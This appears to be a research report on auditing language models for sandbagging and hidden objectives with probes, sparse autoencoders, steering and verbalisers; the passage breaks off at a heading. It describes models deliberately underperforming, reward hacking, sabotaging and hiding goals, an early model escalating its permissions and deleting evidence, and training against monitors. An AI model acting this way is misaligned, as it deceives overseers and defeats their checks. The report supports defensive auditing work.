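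Automation helps most when it finds a problem. If an AI agent reports that suppressing a feature raises M's score by 20 points, a person can check this in an afternoon by rerunning the experiment. When the agent finds nothing, no single experiment can confirm the result, and the auditor has to test whether the agent can detect sandbagging planted in other models. Building realistic test models takes much the same expertise as finding sandbagging by hand, so a shortage of specialists would still limit how many clean results anyone could trust.

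## Running the audit, and what auditors have found

Because specialists are scarce, an auditor should run the cheapest checks first and use slower methods only when there is something for them to explain. For Model M, the work might go in this order:

| Step | What the auditor does | When to stop or turn back |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural search | Reads M's answers, varies the prompts and looks for suspicious failures | M writes that it is failing on purpose, which is already a serious finding |
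| Probe | Trains a probe for deliberate failure, then tells M to fail and checks that the score rises | The score doesn't rise, so the probe does not work on M |
| Inspection of concepts | Reads sparse autoencoder features or verbaliser descriptions for the answers that the probe flags | Nothing suggests an experiment worth running |
| Causal test | Suppresses the suspected direction, or removes the suspected component (ablation), and does the same to random ones | Random changes raise M's score just as much |
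| Attempted refutation | Repeats the test on fresh questions and on models known to be harmless | The effect disappears, or harmless models show it too |

An auditor who stops at any of the last four steps has no finding against M, but has not shown that M is honest, because the tools may have missed the sandbagging. To learn how often that happens, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask people who don't know what the flaw is to find it.

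### A model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues proposed these auditing games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to reward hack, meaning to seek high scores in ways its designers had not intended, and to keep this objective secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API did not.

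This is some evidence that deeper access helps, but only one team worked through the API, so skill or luck could explain its failure. The benefits of interpretability and training data also can't be separated in this game, because access to the two came together. An auditor who can search the training data may find text that describes the flaw and not need to look at activations.

A later experiment on the same game gives a partial answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Both the search and the interpretability tools were key to the agent's success. In one example, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which the agent then confirmed. A developer may therefore hinder an auditor about as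 much by withholding training data as by withholding activations.

The agent found the hidden objective in only 13 per cent of its attempts, partly because it fixated on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42 per cent. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

### Looking for sandbagging

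The hidden-objective game included no harmless models, so it could not measure false alarms. The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging games did include them. In the first, a trial with simple models, investigators caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts and accused none of the three harmless models.

The second game was much harder. Taylor and colleagues describe how three or four investigators received five models, two of which sandbagged. They had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes, but could not train the models. To win, they had to give each sandbagger at least a 90 per cent probability of sandbagging and each harmless model at most 50 per cent.

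They classified only one model correctly, a sandbagger called Oak. They wrongly suspected all three harmless models, and said they were confident that the only model fit for deployment was Cedar, which was the other sandbagger.

The probes had given the investigators better evidence than this. Cedar scored high for deception on many of the tests, and no other model's scores rose so consistently. But harmless quirks of style also set off the probes, and the investigators could not be sure what the probes had learnt to detect, so they gave the probes little weight. The probe for Oak did not work at all. When the investigators told Oak to fail, its score did not rise, so they rightly ignored that probe. An audit of Model M should include the same check.

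In the second phase, the investigators had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They trained all but one on a single correct answer to a test and looked for a jump in the score. This exposed Cedar and cleared one of the harmless models, but the investigators also became less suspicious of Oak, so they finished with two right out of five. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

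Oak sandbagged only on a set of hacking challenges, and the investigators ran out of time before training it on those. Later analysis found that the training would have raised its score on them by 35 percentage points. But one of the harmless models gained 10 points on science questions from the same training, so a moderate rise would have been weak evidence of sandbagging.

Probes did better than transcripts in this game, and fine-tuning did better than both. Fine-tuning requires deep access but no interpretability. After the game, the researchers also tried sparse autoencoders on the two sandbagging models and found features related to errors, hedging and refusal. They could not agree on whether these features would have helped. The original model was not sandbagging, but its most active feature on the same tests concerned refusing unethical requests, which an investigator could easily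 have taken as evidence of sandbagging.

### AuditBench and its successors

Two games with a handful of models are too few to establish which tools work best. AuditBench is larger, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to confess to these behaviours, then had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could chat with the model in every investigation. At the end, it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

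| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text from many openings that a second AI model writes | 58.0% |
| The model writes what a user might say next, with varied prompts from a second AI model | 53.2% |
| The model has to continue replies whose first words a second AI model has chosen | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts from an automated red-teaming agent | 30.9% |
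| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not need access to activations, but they need more control over the prompt than a public chat window gives. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. Steering towards honesty was counterproductive because the steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

The results also depended on how the researchers had planted the flaw. Some models had learnt it from documents describing the behaviour and others from conversations demonstrating it, and some had stronger training against confessing. On the easiest models, which had learnt from documents and had weaker training against confessing, the five interpretability tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models that had learnt from conversations and had the same weaker training, the rate stayed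 at about 34 per cent. On models with the stronger training, the agent did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with the tools than without them.

An average can hide cases where looking inside the model helped a lot. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because features about regulation prompted it to ask the right questions. With an activation oracle, a kind of activation verbaliser that answers questions, it succeeded in 14, though it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

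In another case, the autoencoder gave the agent the right clue, but the agent didn't use it. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without doing the task. The autoencoder showed features related to the format of such problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and never gave the model an impossible problem. A more capable agent or an experienced person might have done so. The low scores for interpretability tools may therefore partly reflect the agent's limitations, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect such gaps to narrow as agents improve.

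AuditBench provides little evidence about false alarms. Every model in it has a planted flaw, and the agent is not penalized for making nine wrong guesses along with a right one, though an audit with that many false accusations would not serve a regulator well.

Newer tools have done better on the benchmark. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested an improved method of steering towards honesty on the models that had learnt from documents. With this steering, the agent found 83 to 91 per cent of the flaws, compared with 42 to 44 per cent without it. The best black-box tool had reached 83 to 87 per cent on the same groups of models, so interpretability has roughly caught up on these easier targets.

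*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports that its method scored higher on AuditBench than any earlier black-box or white-box method. An introspection adapter is a small addition to a model's weights that makes the model describe behaviour it has learnt. Researchers train it on many models whose flaws they know, so the adapter may memorise those models instead of learning a general skill. *WaXup* (2026) found that a standard version quickly memorised its 520 training models, and proposed a training method that improved results on AuditBench. An auditor needs access to the weights to use such an adapter, and the result still needs an independent check because it is a model's report about itself.

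### Automated auditors still need a human reader

Other automated tools examine only a model's behaviour. Anthropic built one agent that writes tests for a specified behaviour, and in 88 per cent of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Another agent holds hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person then has to review.

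That review can determine the audit's outcome. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to judge all five.

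The researcher judged all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each harmless model. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the other two's incriminating transcripts correctly, but these were hard to spot among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

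This audit did not use interpretability, and it did better than the sandbagging investigators had done with probes. But the saboteurs did not try to hide, and one of them wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues claim only that the audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company. The case for using interpretability is strongest for models that would not reveal their goals in this way.

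### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Researchers plant flaws in models so that they know what an audit should find. A flaw that arose by accident in ordinary training might be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point to earlier evidence that teaching a model one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its activations. An accidental flaw may be spread more widely, so tools that do well on AuditBench could miss it.

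A model that decided for itself to sandbag might instead be easier to detect than the models Taylor and colleagues studied. They trained their models directly to underperform, so the models did not have to reason in writing about when to do it. A model that made the decision itself might reveal its reasoning, at least while developers can still read it. It might also represent the sandbagging more clearly internally, which would help a probe. But it could also adapt to the audit, which a model with a fixed habit of failing cannot do.

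Sometimes a model barely shows the flaw planted in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed, so an auditor who finds nothing wrong with one of the other six may have had little to find. The success rates in the table come from larger models, which all showed their planted behaviour more than the original model did, some much more strongly than others.

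According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether a tool that helps find planted behaviours will also help find natural ones. Until someone knows, an auditor of Model M should plant sandbagging in several copies of M, using different training methods, and make harmless changes to other copies. The auditor can then measure the detection rate on the first group and the false-alarm rate on the second. Both rates would still come from artificial cases, but they would apply to M and to the auditor's own tools. If the detection rate varied widely between training methods, the auditor would have little reason to expect any one of those rates to hold for a natural flaw.

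### Findings on production models

Developers have begun to use white-box tools on models before releasing them, and some of the problems they report arose naturally. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes two findings from activation verbalisers that Anthropic published in 2026, apart from its work on evaluation awareness.

During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to gain permissions it did not have, then removed the evidence. In descriptions of its activations, the removal appeared as an attempt to avoid detection, and parts of the exploit appeared as deliberately designed to look innocuous.

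The finding about the grader is probably the better evidence that verbalisers add something to what the transcript shows. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses the common objection that a verbaliser can work out what text the model is processing and comment on that, without revealing anything else about the activation. Anyone who read a transcript in which a model broke a rule and deleted the traces would suspect a cover-up, and a verbaliser might infer one in the same way. The grader would have been harder to infer from the text, although a verbaliser might have guessed that such an exercise usually has one.

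A good reconstruction of the activation also does not show that a description is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstruction score compares lists of numbers, not claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, yet simple probes were still better at classifying the same activations. An auditor who already knows what to look for should therefore train a probe and use a verbaliser mainly to get ideas.

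An outsider with the logs could establish that Mythos Preview had used the exploit and deleted the evidence. To check the motive, they would need the early version of the model, its activations and a verbaliser trained for it, and preferably permission to steer the model and see whether it stopped hiding what it had done. METR's team inside Anthropic is probably the outside group best placed to do this, if the ban on sharing the model's architecture still lets it work with activations; other outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account.

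Outsiders can at least test the method on open models. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens* describes twelve altered versions of four open models, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Verbalisers trained for the original models named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of the positions in the text. Reusing a verbaliser in this way would help an auditor who receives an updated model and can't afford to train a new verbaliser. The auditor would still have to notice the word among everything else in the descriptions, without knowing there was a secret word to find.

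### Finding information in a model without being able to use it

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's mistake can be corrected when a probe shows that the model has recognised a danger it fails to mention. The test used 400 medical cases, of which physicians had judged 144 to be hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, identified 65 of the hazards, or 45 per cent. Yet a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with a near-perfect score of 0.982, where guessing would give 0.5.

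The researchers tried four ways of changing a model's internals to correct its mistakes. One used Steerling-8B, a model built around medical concepts that people can adjust, and the other three used Qwen.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting hazard concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Adjusting random concepts in Steerling-8B, as a control | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
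| Raising sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting activations at a layer chosen by tracking hazard words | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Steering along the direction that separated caught from missed hazards, at the highest strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Only the last method produced a clear improvement, and it left 76 per cent of the missed hazards uncorrected. Basu and colleagues conclude that methods like these may have fundamental limits, and that people who write safety rules should not assume interpretability makes errors correctable.

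The practical result is sobering, but the gap between the information inside Qwen and the answers it gave is probably smaller than reported. The researchers calculate a gap of 53 points by subtracting 45 per cent from 98.2 per cent, but the two figures measure different things. The probe may also have had an easier task than recognising danger. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were messages from real patients. A probe that had learnt only to tell invented cases from real messages would score about 0.83.

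The sparse autoencoder's failure is weak evidence about how better ones would perform. The researchers trained it on about 63,000 tokens, whereas Google used billions for Gemma Scope. On average, 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at once, far too many for each to stand for a distinct concept.

The study is still relevant to Model M because the causal test uses the same kind of intervention. Amplifying features strongly associated with hazards changed none of Qwen's answers. If suppressing a direction in M also changes nothing, that is weak evidence that M is honest, unless the same suppression has restored the scores of copies with planted sandbagging.

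## Checking that a method gives repeatable answers

If suppressing a direction restores the scores of copies of Model M with planted sandbagging, the auditor knows that the test worked once, for one team. A regulator who relies on the result also needs to know whether a second team would reach the same conclusion.

A validated measurement needs at least five things. It needs a definition of the quantity, so that two auditors who report "deception" mean the same thing. It also needs test cases with known answers, error rates measured on those cases, and agreement between analysts who work separately. Finally, the result has to hold after the developer updates the model, or someone has to repeat the measurement.

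| Method | Defined quantity | Cases with known answers | Error rates | Agreement between analysts | Stability across model versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Yes, if the property is well defined | Models told or trained to lie | Yes, but they vary with the kind of lie | Depends on the layer and the training examples | Needs retesting, and often retraining |
| Sparse autoencoder | Partly | Mostly artificial data | Partly, for feature labels | Training runs give different features | Most features seem to survive chat training |
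| Circuit | Partly, with several rival measures | A few purpose-built models | Few | Poor on one small model | Little evidence |
| Steering | Yes, a change in behaviour | Models with planted flaws | Sometimes | Little evidence | Little evidence |
| Activation verbaliser | No, it produces free text | Models with planted secrets | Partly | Little evidence | Works weakly on altered versions |

No method in the table has all five. A probe for one narrow property comes closest, because an auditor can at least count its mistakes. Circuits offer more detailed explanations, but analysts can disagree badly about those explanations.

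### How often analyses of one model disagree

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third that found both partly correct. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measures how often such conflicts could arise if developers used circuits as evidence under the EU AI Act, which requires them to document the general logic of high-risk systems.

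The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. To find a circuit, an analyst scores each of the model's 32,491 connections by how much it affects the answer, then keeps the most important ones. The analyst has to choose a scoring method, what to put in place of a removed connection's signal, which altered sentences to take replacement signals from, how to compare the circuit with the full model, and how closely the two must match. The wording and random sample of the prompts can also vary. Mahale took every option from published software and registered the analysis plan before the main run.

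The plan had 18,480 combinations of settings, called specifications. One of the seven scoring methods crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit matched as closely as required. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a claim about which layers mattered most and how widely the circuit spread through the model.

Mahale's flip rate, F, is the probability that two specifications picked at random lead to different claims:

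F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where N is the number of specifications that produced a claim, n_c is the number that produced claim c, and the sum runs over all the claims. The modal share, π\*, is the share that produced the commonest claim:

π\* = max(n_c) / N.

Under Mahale's criterion, a developer may file the evidence only if π\* ≥ 1 − α, where α is the share of analyses that can disagree before the authority rejects the evidence.

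Suppose ten analysts examine a model. Five attribute a behaviour to the early layers, three to the late layers and two to the middle ones. The share of pairs of analysts who disagree is F = 1 − (5×4 + 3×2 + 2×1)/(10×9) = 1 − 28/90, or about 0.689. The modal share, the fraction of analysts who gave the most common answer, is 0.5, so the evidence fails a 20 per cent tolerance, which requires 0.8. A split of eight to two would pass, but F would still be about 0.36, which is more disagreement than an authority that chose a 20 per cent tolerance might expect.

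In Mahale's study, 73.2 per cent of pairs disagreed. The most common claim, with a share of only 41.1 per cent, was that a widely spread circuit worked mainly in the early layers. The second most common, with 28.5 per cent, was that a small circuit worked mainly in the late layers. A regulator who received one filing making each claim would have contradictory accounts of how the same model does the same task.

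Agreeing on one setting would reduce disagreement only a little. The most influential setting was how analysts compare the circuit with the full model, and even when they do this in the same way, 59.4 per cent of pairs still disagree. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The rate falls to 27.1 per cent if analysts make claims only about layers and compare only circuits of the same size.

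The circuits might have performed the same computation in different ways, in which case the disagreement would matter less. Mahale checked this by comparing which sentences each circuit completed correctly. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60 per cent of sentences, hardly more than chance would produce given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

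Still, the circuits carry some information. With size held fixed, 27.5 per cent of pairs disagreed, compared with 42.3 per cent for random circuits of the same sizes. This advantage disappeared for circuits of 500 to 2,000 connections, because random circuits that large touch nearly every part of the model, so they almost always yield the same claim.

The filing criterion has a weakness. At 5,000 connections or more, every circuit Mahale found led to the same claim, but so did every random circuit. Such evidence would pass at any tolerance, yet a regulator would learn almost nothing from it. A developer should therefore also have to show that its claim is more stable than one based on random circuits.

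Mahale worked alone, on one small model from 2019 and one task, and acknowledges that the result might differ for larger models. A replication on another small model was planned but had not started. The flip rate also gives every specification equal weight, whereas real analysts tend to use a few popular settings and might disagree less. On the other hand, it excludes the specifications that produced no circuit. If "no circuit found" counted as an answer, it would be the most common one, at 52 per cent.

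Researchers seldom report this kind of variation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate that depends on the sampled prompts and the analyst's procedure as well as on the model, but papers on circuits rarely include a margin of error.

### When several explanations fit equally well

Analysts might disagree even if they made no mistakes, because several explanations can fit a model's behaviour equally well. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for it in networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation.

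One of the networks Méloux and colleagues studied computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether only the first is true, then whether only the second is. Both methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms and found perfect matches for both inside the same network, each in several places. The matches held even when they changed the internal values that supposedly represented an intermediate step. They also found many circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit.

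XOR has only four possible inputs, so no further input could have shown which explanation was right. A language model has practically unlimited inputs, so two explanations that fit every tested input may predict different behaviour on others. An auditor with two explanations for Model M's low score should look for a question to which they predict different answers, and ask M. The result can rule out a wrong explanation, though more than one may still fit.

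Non-identifiability matters less for a narrow claim about cause and effect. If suppressing a direction reliably raises M's score and suppressing random directions does not, that remains true whichever explanation of the mechanism is correct. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic position that an explanation only has to support predictions or interventions. This standard suits the test specified for M, but a developer who says they understand why M refuses dangerous requests is making a stronger claim.

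### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers have built benchmarks to compare methods on shared tasks. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests circuits and features. *SAEBench* (2025) tests sparse autoencoders on real models, and *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests them on artificial data. Liars' Bench, which tests lie detectors, contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, according to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026).

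| Benchmark | What it measures | What an auditor would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| MIB | Whether a method finds the parts of a model that produce an answer | Results for dangerous behaviour and frontier models |
| SAEBench | How well an autoencoder's features match known concepts | The chance that it misses a dangerous concept |
| SynthSAEBench | How well an autoencoder recovers features planted in artificial data | Evidence from a real model |
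| Liars' Bench | How well a detector separates lies from honest answers | Results for closed frontier models and for deception through actions |

MIB scores a circuit by its faithfulness,

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to another, N is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else disabled, and ∅ is the model with everything disabled. If m is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and 0 with everything disabled, f is 0.75. Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits of many sizes, so that a method's score does not depend on where the analyst stops adding connections.

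A faithful circuit may still not be the one the model uses, so the researchers also tested the methods on a model they had trained to contain a known circuit. The best method scored 0.81 for separating that circuit's connections from the rest, while random guessing scored 0.44. A method that measures the exact effect of removing each connection individually scored only 0.28. This may be partly because the researchers ran it on fewer examples, as it is slow, but the effect of removing one connection may also be a poor guide to the effect of removing several at once.

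The second part of MIB checks whether features carry a particular piece of information. Researchers copy the features from one prompt's run into another's and see whether the answer changes as predicted. In tests on Gemma 2 2B's answers to school science questions, the prediction held 70 per cent of the time with sparse autoencoder features and 82 per cent with ordinary neurons, averaged across layers. Methods have since improved, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several circuit-finding methods and filtering out components whose contribution was unstable worked particularly well.

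The benchmark's tasks are very different from the work of auditing Model M. They involve names, sums, the colours of objects and school science, and the largest model tested has 8 billion parameters. The tests of features also exclude every example that the model answers wrongly, but the auditor wants to explain M's wrong answers.

#### Tests of sparse autoencoders

SAEBench became the usual way to compare autoencoders, but some of its tests are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the tests five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. The most stable scores varied by about 0.2 per cent. One test switches off features and checks whether this impairs only the intended concept, and its scores varied by 23 per cent at one setting. At another setting, its scores fell as the autoencoders trained, as if training made them worse. Scores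 on a second test also fell during training.

Chanin also trained four similar autoencoders from three random starting points each. On nine of the measures, a different autoencoder scored best from each starting point, so a developer who ran such a test once could easily choose a tool by luck. The most reliable test used 113 datasets, up from five in an earlier version, so better benchmarks seem possible.

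Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, but researchers can choose the features in artificial data and check whether an autoencoder finds them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that one type of autoencoder rebuilt artificial activations better without learning the features they had planted. A developer therefore can't show that its features are real by citing a good reconstruction score. The researchers describe their benchmark as a minimum test, because an autoencoder that fails under such favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a real model, but passing does not guarantee that it will.

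#### Tests of lie detectors

Liars' Bench comes closest to what an auditor of Model M needs. In one of its settings, described in *Telling FIBS* (2026), researchers trained models to answer true-or-false questions wrongly only when the prompt began with a certain kind of phrase, such as a man's first name or a formal greeting. In other settings, models lie for different reasons.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on four of the settings with Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. As in Goyal and colleagues' tests, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the scores of a probe trained on the same setting it was tested on, which reads the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether the model had lied.

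| What the model lies about | Probe at an early layer | Probe at a later layer | Probe trained on the same setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A property it has to convince the user of, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

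The last column shows that the model's activations usually contain the relevant information, but the general probes often misinterpret it. In the final row, they scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Reversing the scores would correct that row but make the first one wrong, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar kind of lie would not know whether to reverse them. With an ordinary cutoff, the later-layer probe caught 99 per cent of the lies in the first setting and almost none in the last. An error rate is therefore meaningful only if the auditor states which kind of lie it was measured on.

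High scores can also come from clues unrelated to lying. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that probes scored above 0.96 on tests of sandbagging and insider trading, but that later work found such probes relied partly on spurious correlations.

The labels used to train a probe may also be wrong. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) examined one dataset in which models told to lie did not do so in 29 to 41 per cent of cases. For example, a model told to deceive was asked which mammal builds a lodge and correctly answered that beavers do. If a researcher labelled every answer given under such instructions as a lie, the probe would be trained on many true statements mislabelled as lies. The direction for Model M comes from similar instructions, so the auditor should first remove the cases in which M was told to fail but answered correctly.

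### Safeguards for automated interpretation

A single language model that labels features may repeat the same mistake thousands of times, whereas several people are likely to make different ones. A second run of the model might therefore agree with the first and still be wrong.

Barez and colleagues propose five layers of safeguards for a system that explains a model's features. First, experts would review a random sample of the explanations without knowing which ones the automated checks had flagged. Second, the system would generate explanations again with different settings or a different model, test some of them by changing the activations of the model being explained, and send inconsistent ones for review. Third, auditors would plant features designed to fool the system. Fourth, they would test it on features that people already understand and report its estimated error rate with every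 result. Fifth, regulators would treat unchecked explanations as hypotheses, keep track of versions, and repeat the checks when the system or the model changes.

The suggested 5 per cent sample could be wasteful. For the Model M budget, it would mean 5,000 checks costing about $188,000, more than the entire probe-only audit. Increasing the sample from 400 to 5,000 would only narrow the margin of error from about 3 percentage points to 0.8. The extra money would be better spent on the features that support the audit's conclusion and on planted ones.

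### What standards bodies have covered

Lan and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the field had no standardised system for auditing interpretability experiments. The best-known official standards address related problems. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A company can meet them without examining a model's activations. ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes approaches to explainability but is not a pass-or-fail test for probes or circuits.

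The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 that lists explainability and interpretability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. One of NIST's 2021 principles of explainable AI requires an explanation to correctly reflect how a system produced its output. An auditor should demand this of any circuit, but the principle does not specify how to measure it.

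The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards to support the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, companies can use the Code of Practice, which mentions access to activations but sets no accuracy requirement for probes. None of these documents sets an acceptable error rate for reading the internals of a frontier model.

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where people could add failed replications and criticism to published findings at any time, and experts could turn the practices that work into guidelines. The platform would also track which claims depend on which arguments, so that when one result failed, an auditor could see which other claims were in doubt.

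Barez and colleagues would judge methods on how accurately they attribute a behaviour to components, how much of it they explain, how stable the results are, whether the components cause the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanation. One of their measures of stability is the gap between the highest and lowest results under different settings, divided by the average. If suppressing M's direction raised its score by 8, 10 and 12 points under three reasonable settings, this measure would be (12 − 8)/10 = 0.4. They acknowledge that thresholds for such measures may be arbitrary and that testing everything could be too expensive.

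### What a first standard could fix now

A first standard could specify what auditors must report without choosing a method for them. For any result based on a model's internals, the report should give:

- the exact model, software and settings, and how the auditor defined the property and labelled the test cases;
- detection and false-alarm rates for each kind of test case separately;
- the results under every reasonable setting, including those that produced no answer, with the flip rate and modal share if the result is a claim in words;
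- the same analysis on a random baseline, such as random directions or circuits of equal size;
- the changes to the model after which someone must repeat the work.

Mahale's protocol already includes some of this, but it lets the developer declare which settings are reasonable, as long as each has a citation. A developer could therefore leave out settings that gave inconvenient answers. To prevent this, an independent body should maintain the list of reasonable settings and let auditors propose additions.

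It is too early for a standard to require a particular tool or layer, or to set a general pass mark. A standard written in 2025 might well have required SAEBench, which would have made developers report two scores that Chanin now advises against using. Standardising the most obvious part of a method can also make little difference. In Mahale's study, the method of replacing removed signals accounted for most of the variation in circuit size, but requiring the same type of replacement would have reduced disagreement only from 73.2 to 70.1 per cent.

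An authority could eliminate disagreement between auditors by requiring them all to use the same settings, but then they might all make the same mistake. Developers could also train their models to pass a fixed public test. The authority could reduce both risks by keeping some test cases secret and replacing them regularly.

Waiting for better science also has drawbacks. Orgad and colleagues note that interpretability researchers can publish without showing improvement on an established benchmark, so they face little pressure to agree on one. Meanwhile, a developer can try dozens of settings and publish only the most reassuring result. A reporting standard would make that harder immediately, even though nobody yet knows which settings are best.

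## How strong the evidence must be for each decision

With a reporting standard, a regulator would know how often a probe is wrong but would still have to decide what to do when the probe flags Model M. A false alarm wastes a few weeks if it only leads to another test, but it could wreck a treaty if it leads one government to publicly accuse another of cheating.

### What one probe result is worth

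Suppose that 2 per cent of models like M sandbag. A probe catches 90 per cent of them, but also flags 5 per cent of honest models by mistake. Out of 1,000 models, 20 sandbag and the probe flags 18 of those. It also flags 49 of the 980 honest ones. The chance that a flagged model is sandbagging is

18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 0.27,

or 27 per cent. Most flagged models are honest, simply because there are so many more honest models for the probe to be wrong about.

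Odds make it easier to combine results. Before the test, the odds that M sandbags are 2 to 98. A positive result multiplies these odds by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Here that is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, so the odds become 36 to 98. If a second tool with the same rates also flags M, and its errors are independent of the first tool's, the odds become 648 to 98, a probability of 87 per cent.

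A clean result lowers the probability that a model is sandbagging. The probe misses 2 of the 20 sandbagging models and clears 931 honest ones, so the chance that a cleared model is sandbagging is 2/933, or about 0.2 per cent. But developers can train models, deliberately or by accident, to mislead monitors. If M's developer has trained it against this probe and detection has fallen to 20 per cent, the probe misses 16 of the 20 and the chance is 16/947, or 1.7 per cent, only slightly lower than before the test. The clean result looks the same in both cases, so the auditor needs training records or tests on copies of M to know which figure applies.

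The starting figure of 2 per cent is invented, and nobody knows the real one. It matters a great deal:

| Chance before the test | After one positive | After two independent positives | After one clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 24% | 0.01% |
| 2% | 27% | 87% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 82% | 99% | 2.6% |

Two auditors with identical probe results could therefore reach opposite conclusions. An auditor should report the error rates separately from any starting figure, so that readers can use their own starting figure instead. The starting figure should be higher when there is already reason for suspicion, for example if M does far worse at virology than at related subjects.

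### Why two tools are rarely independent

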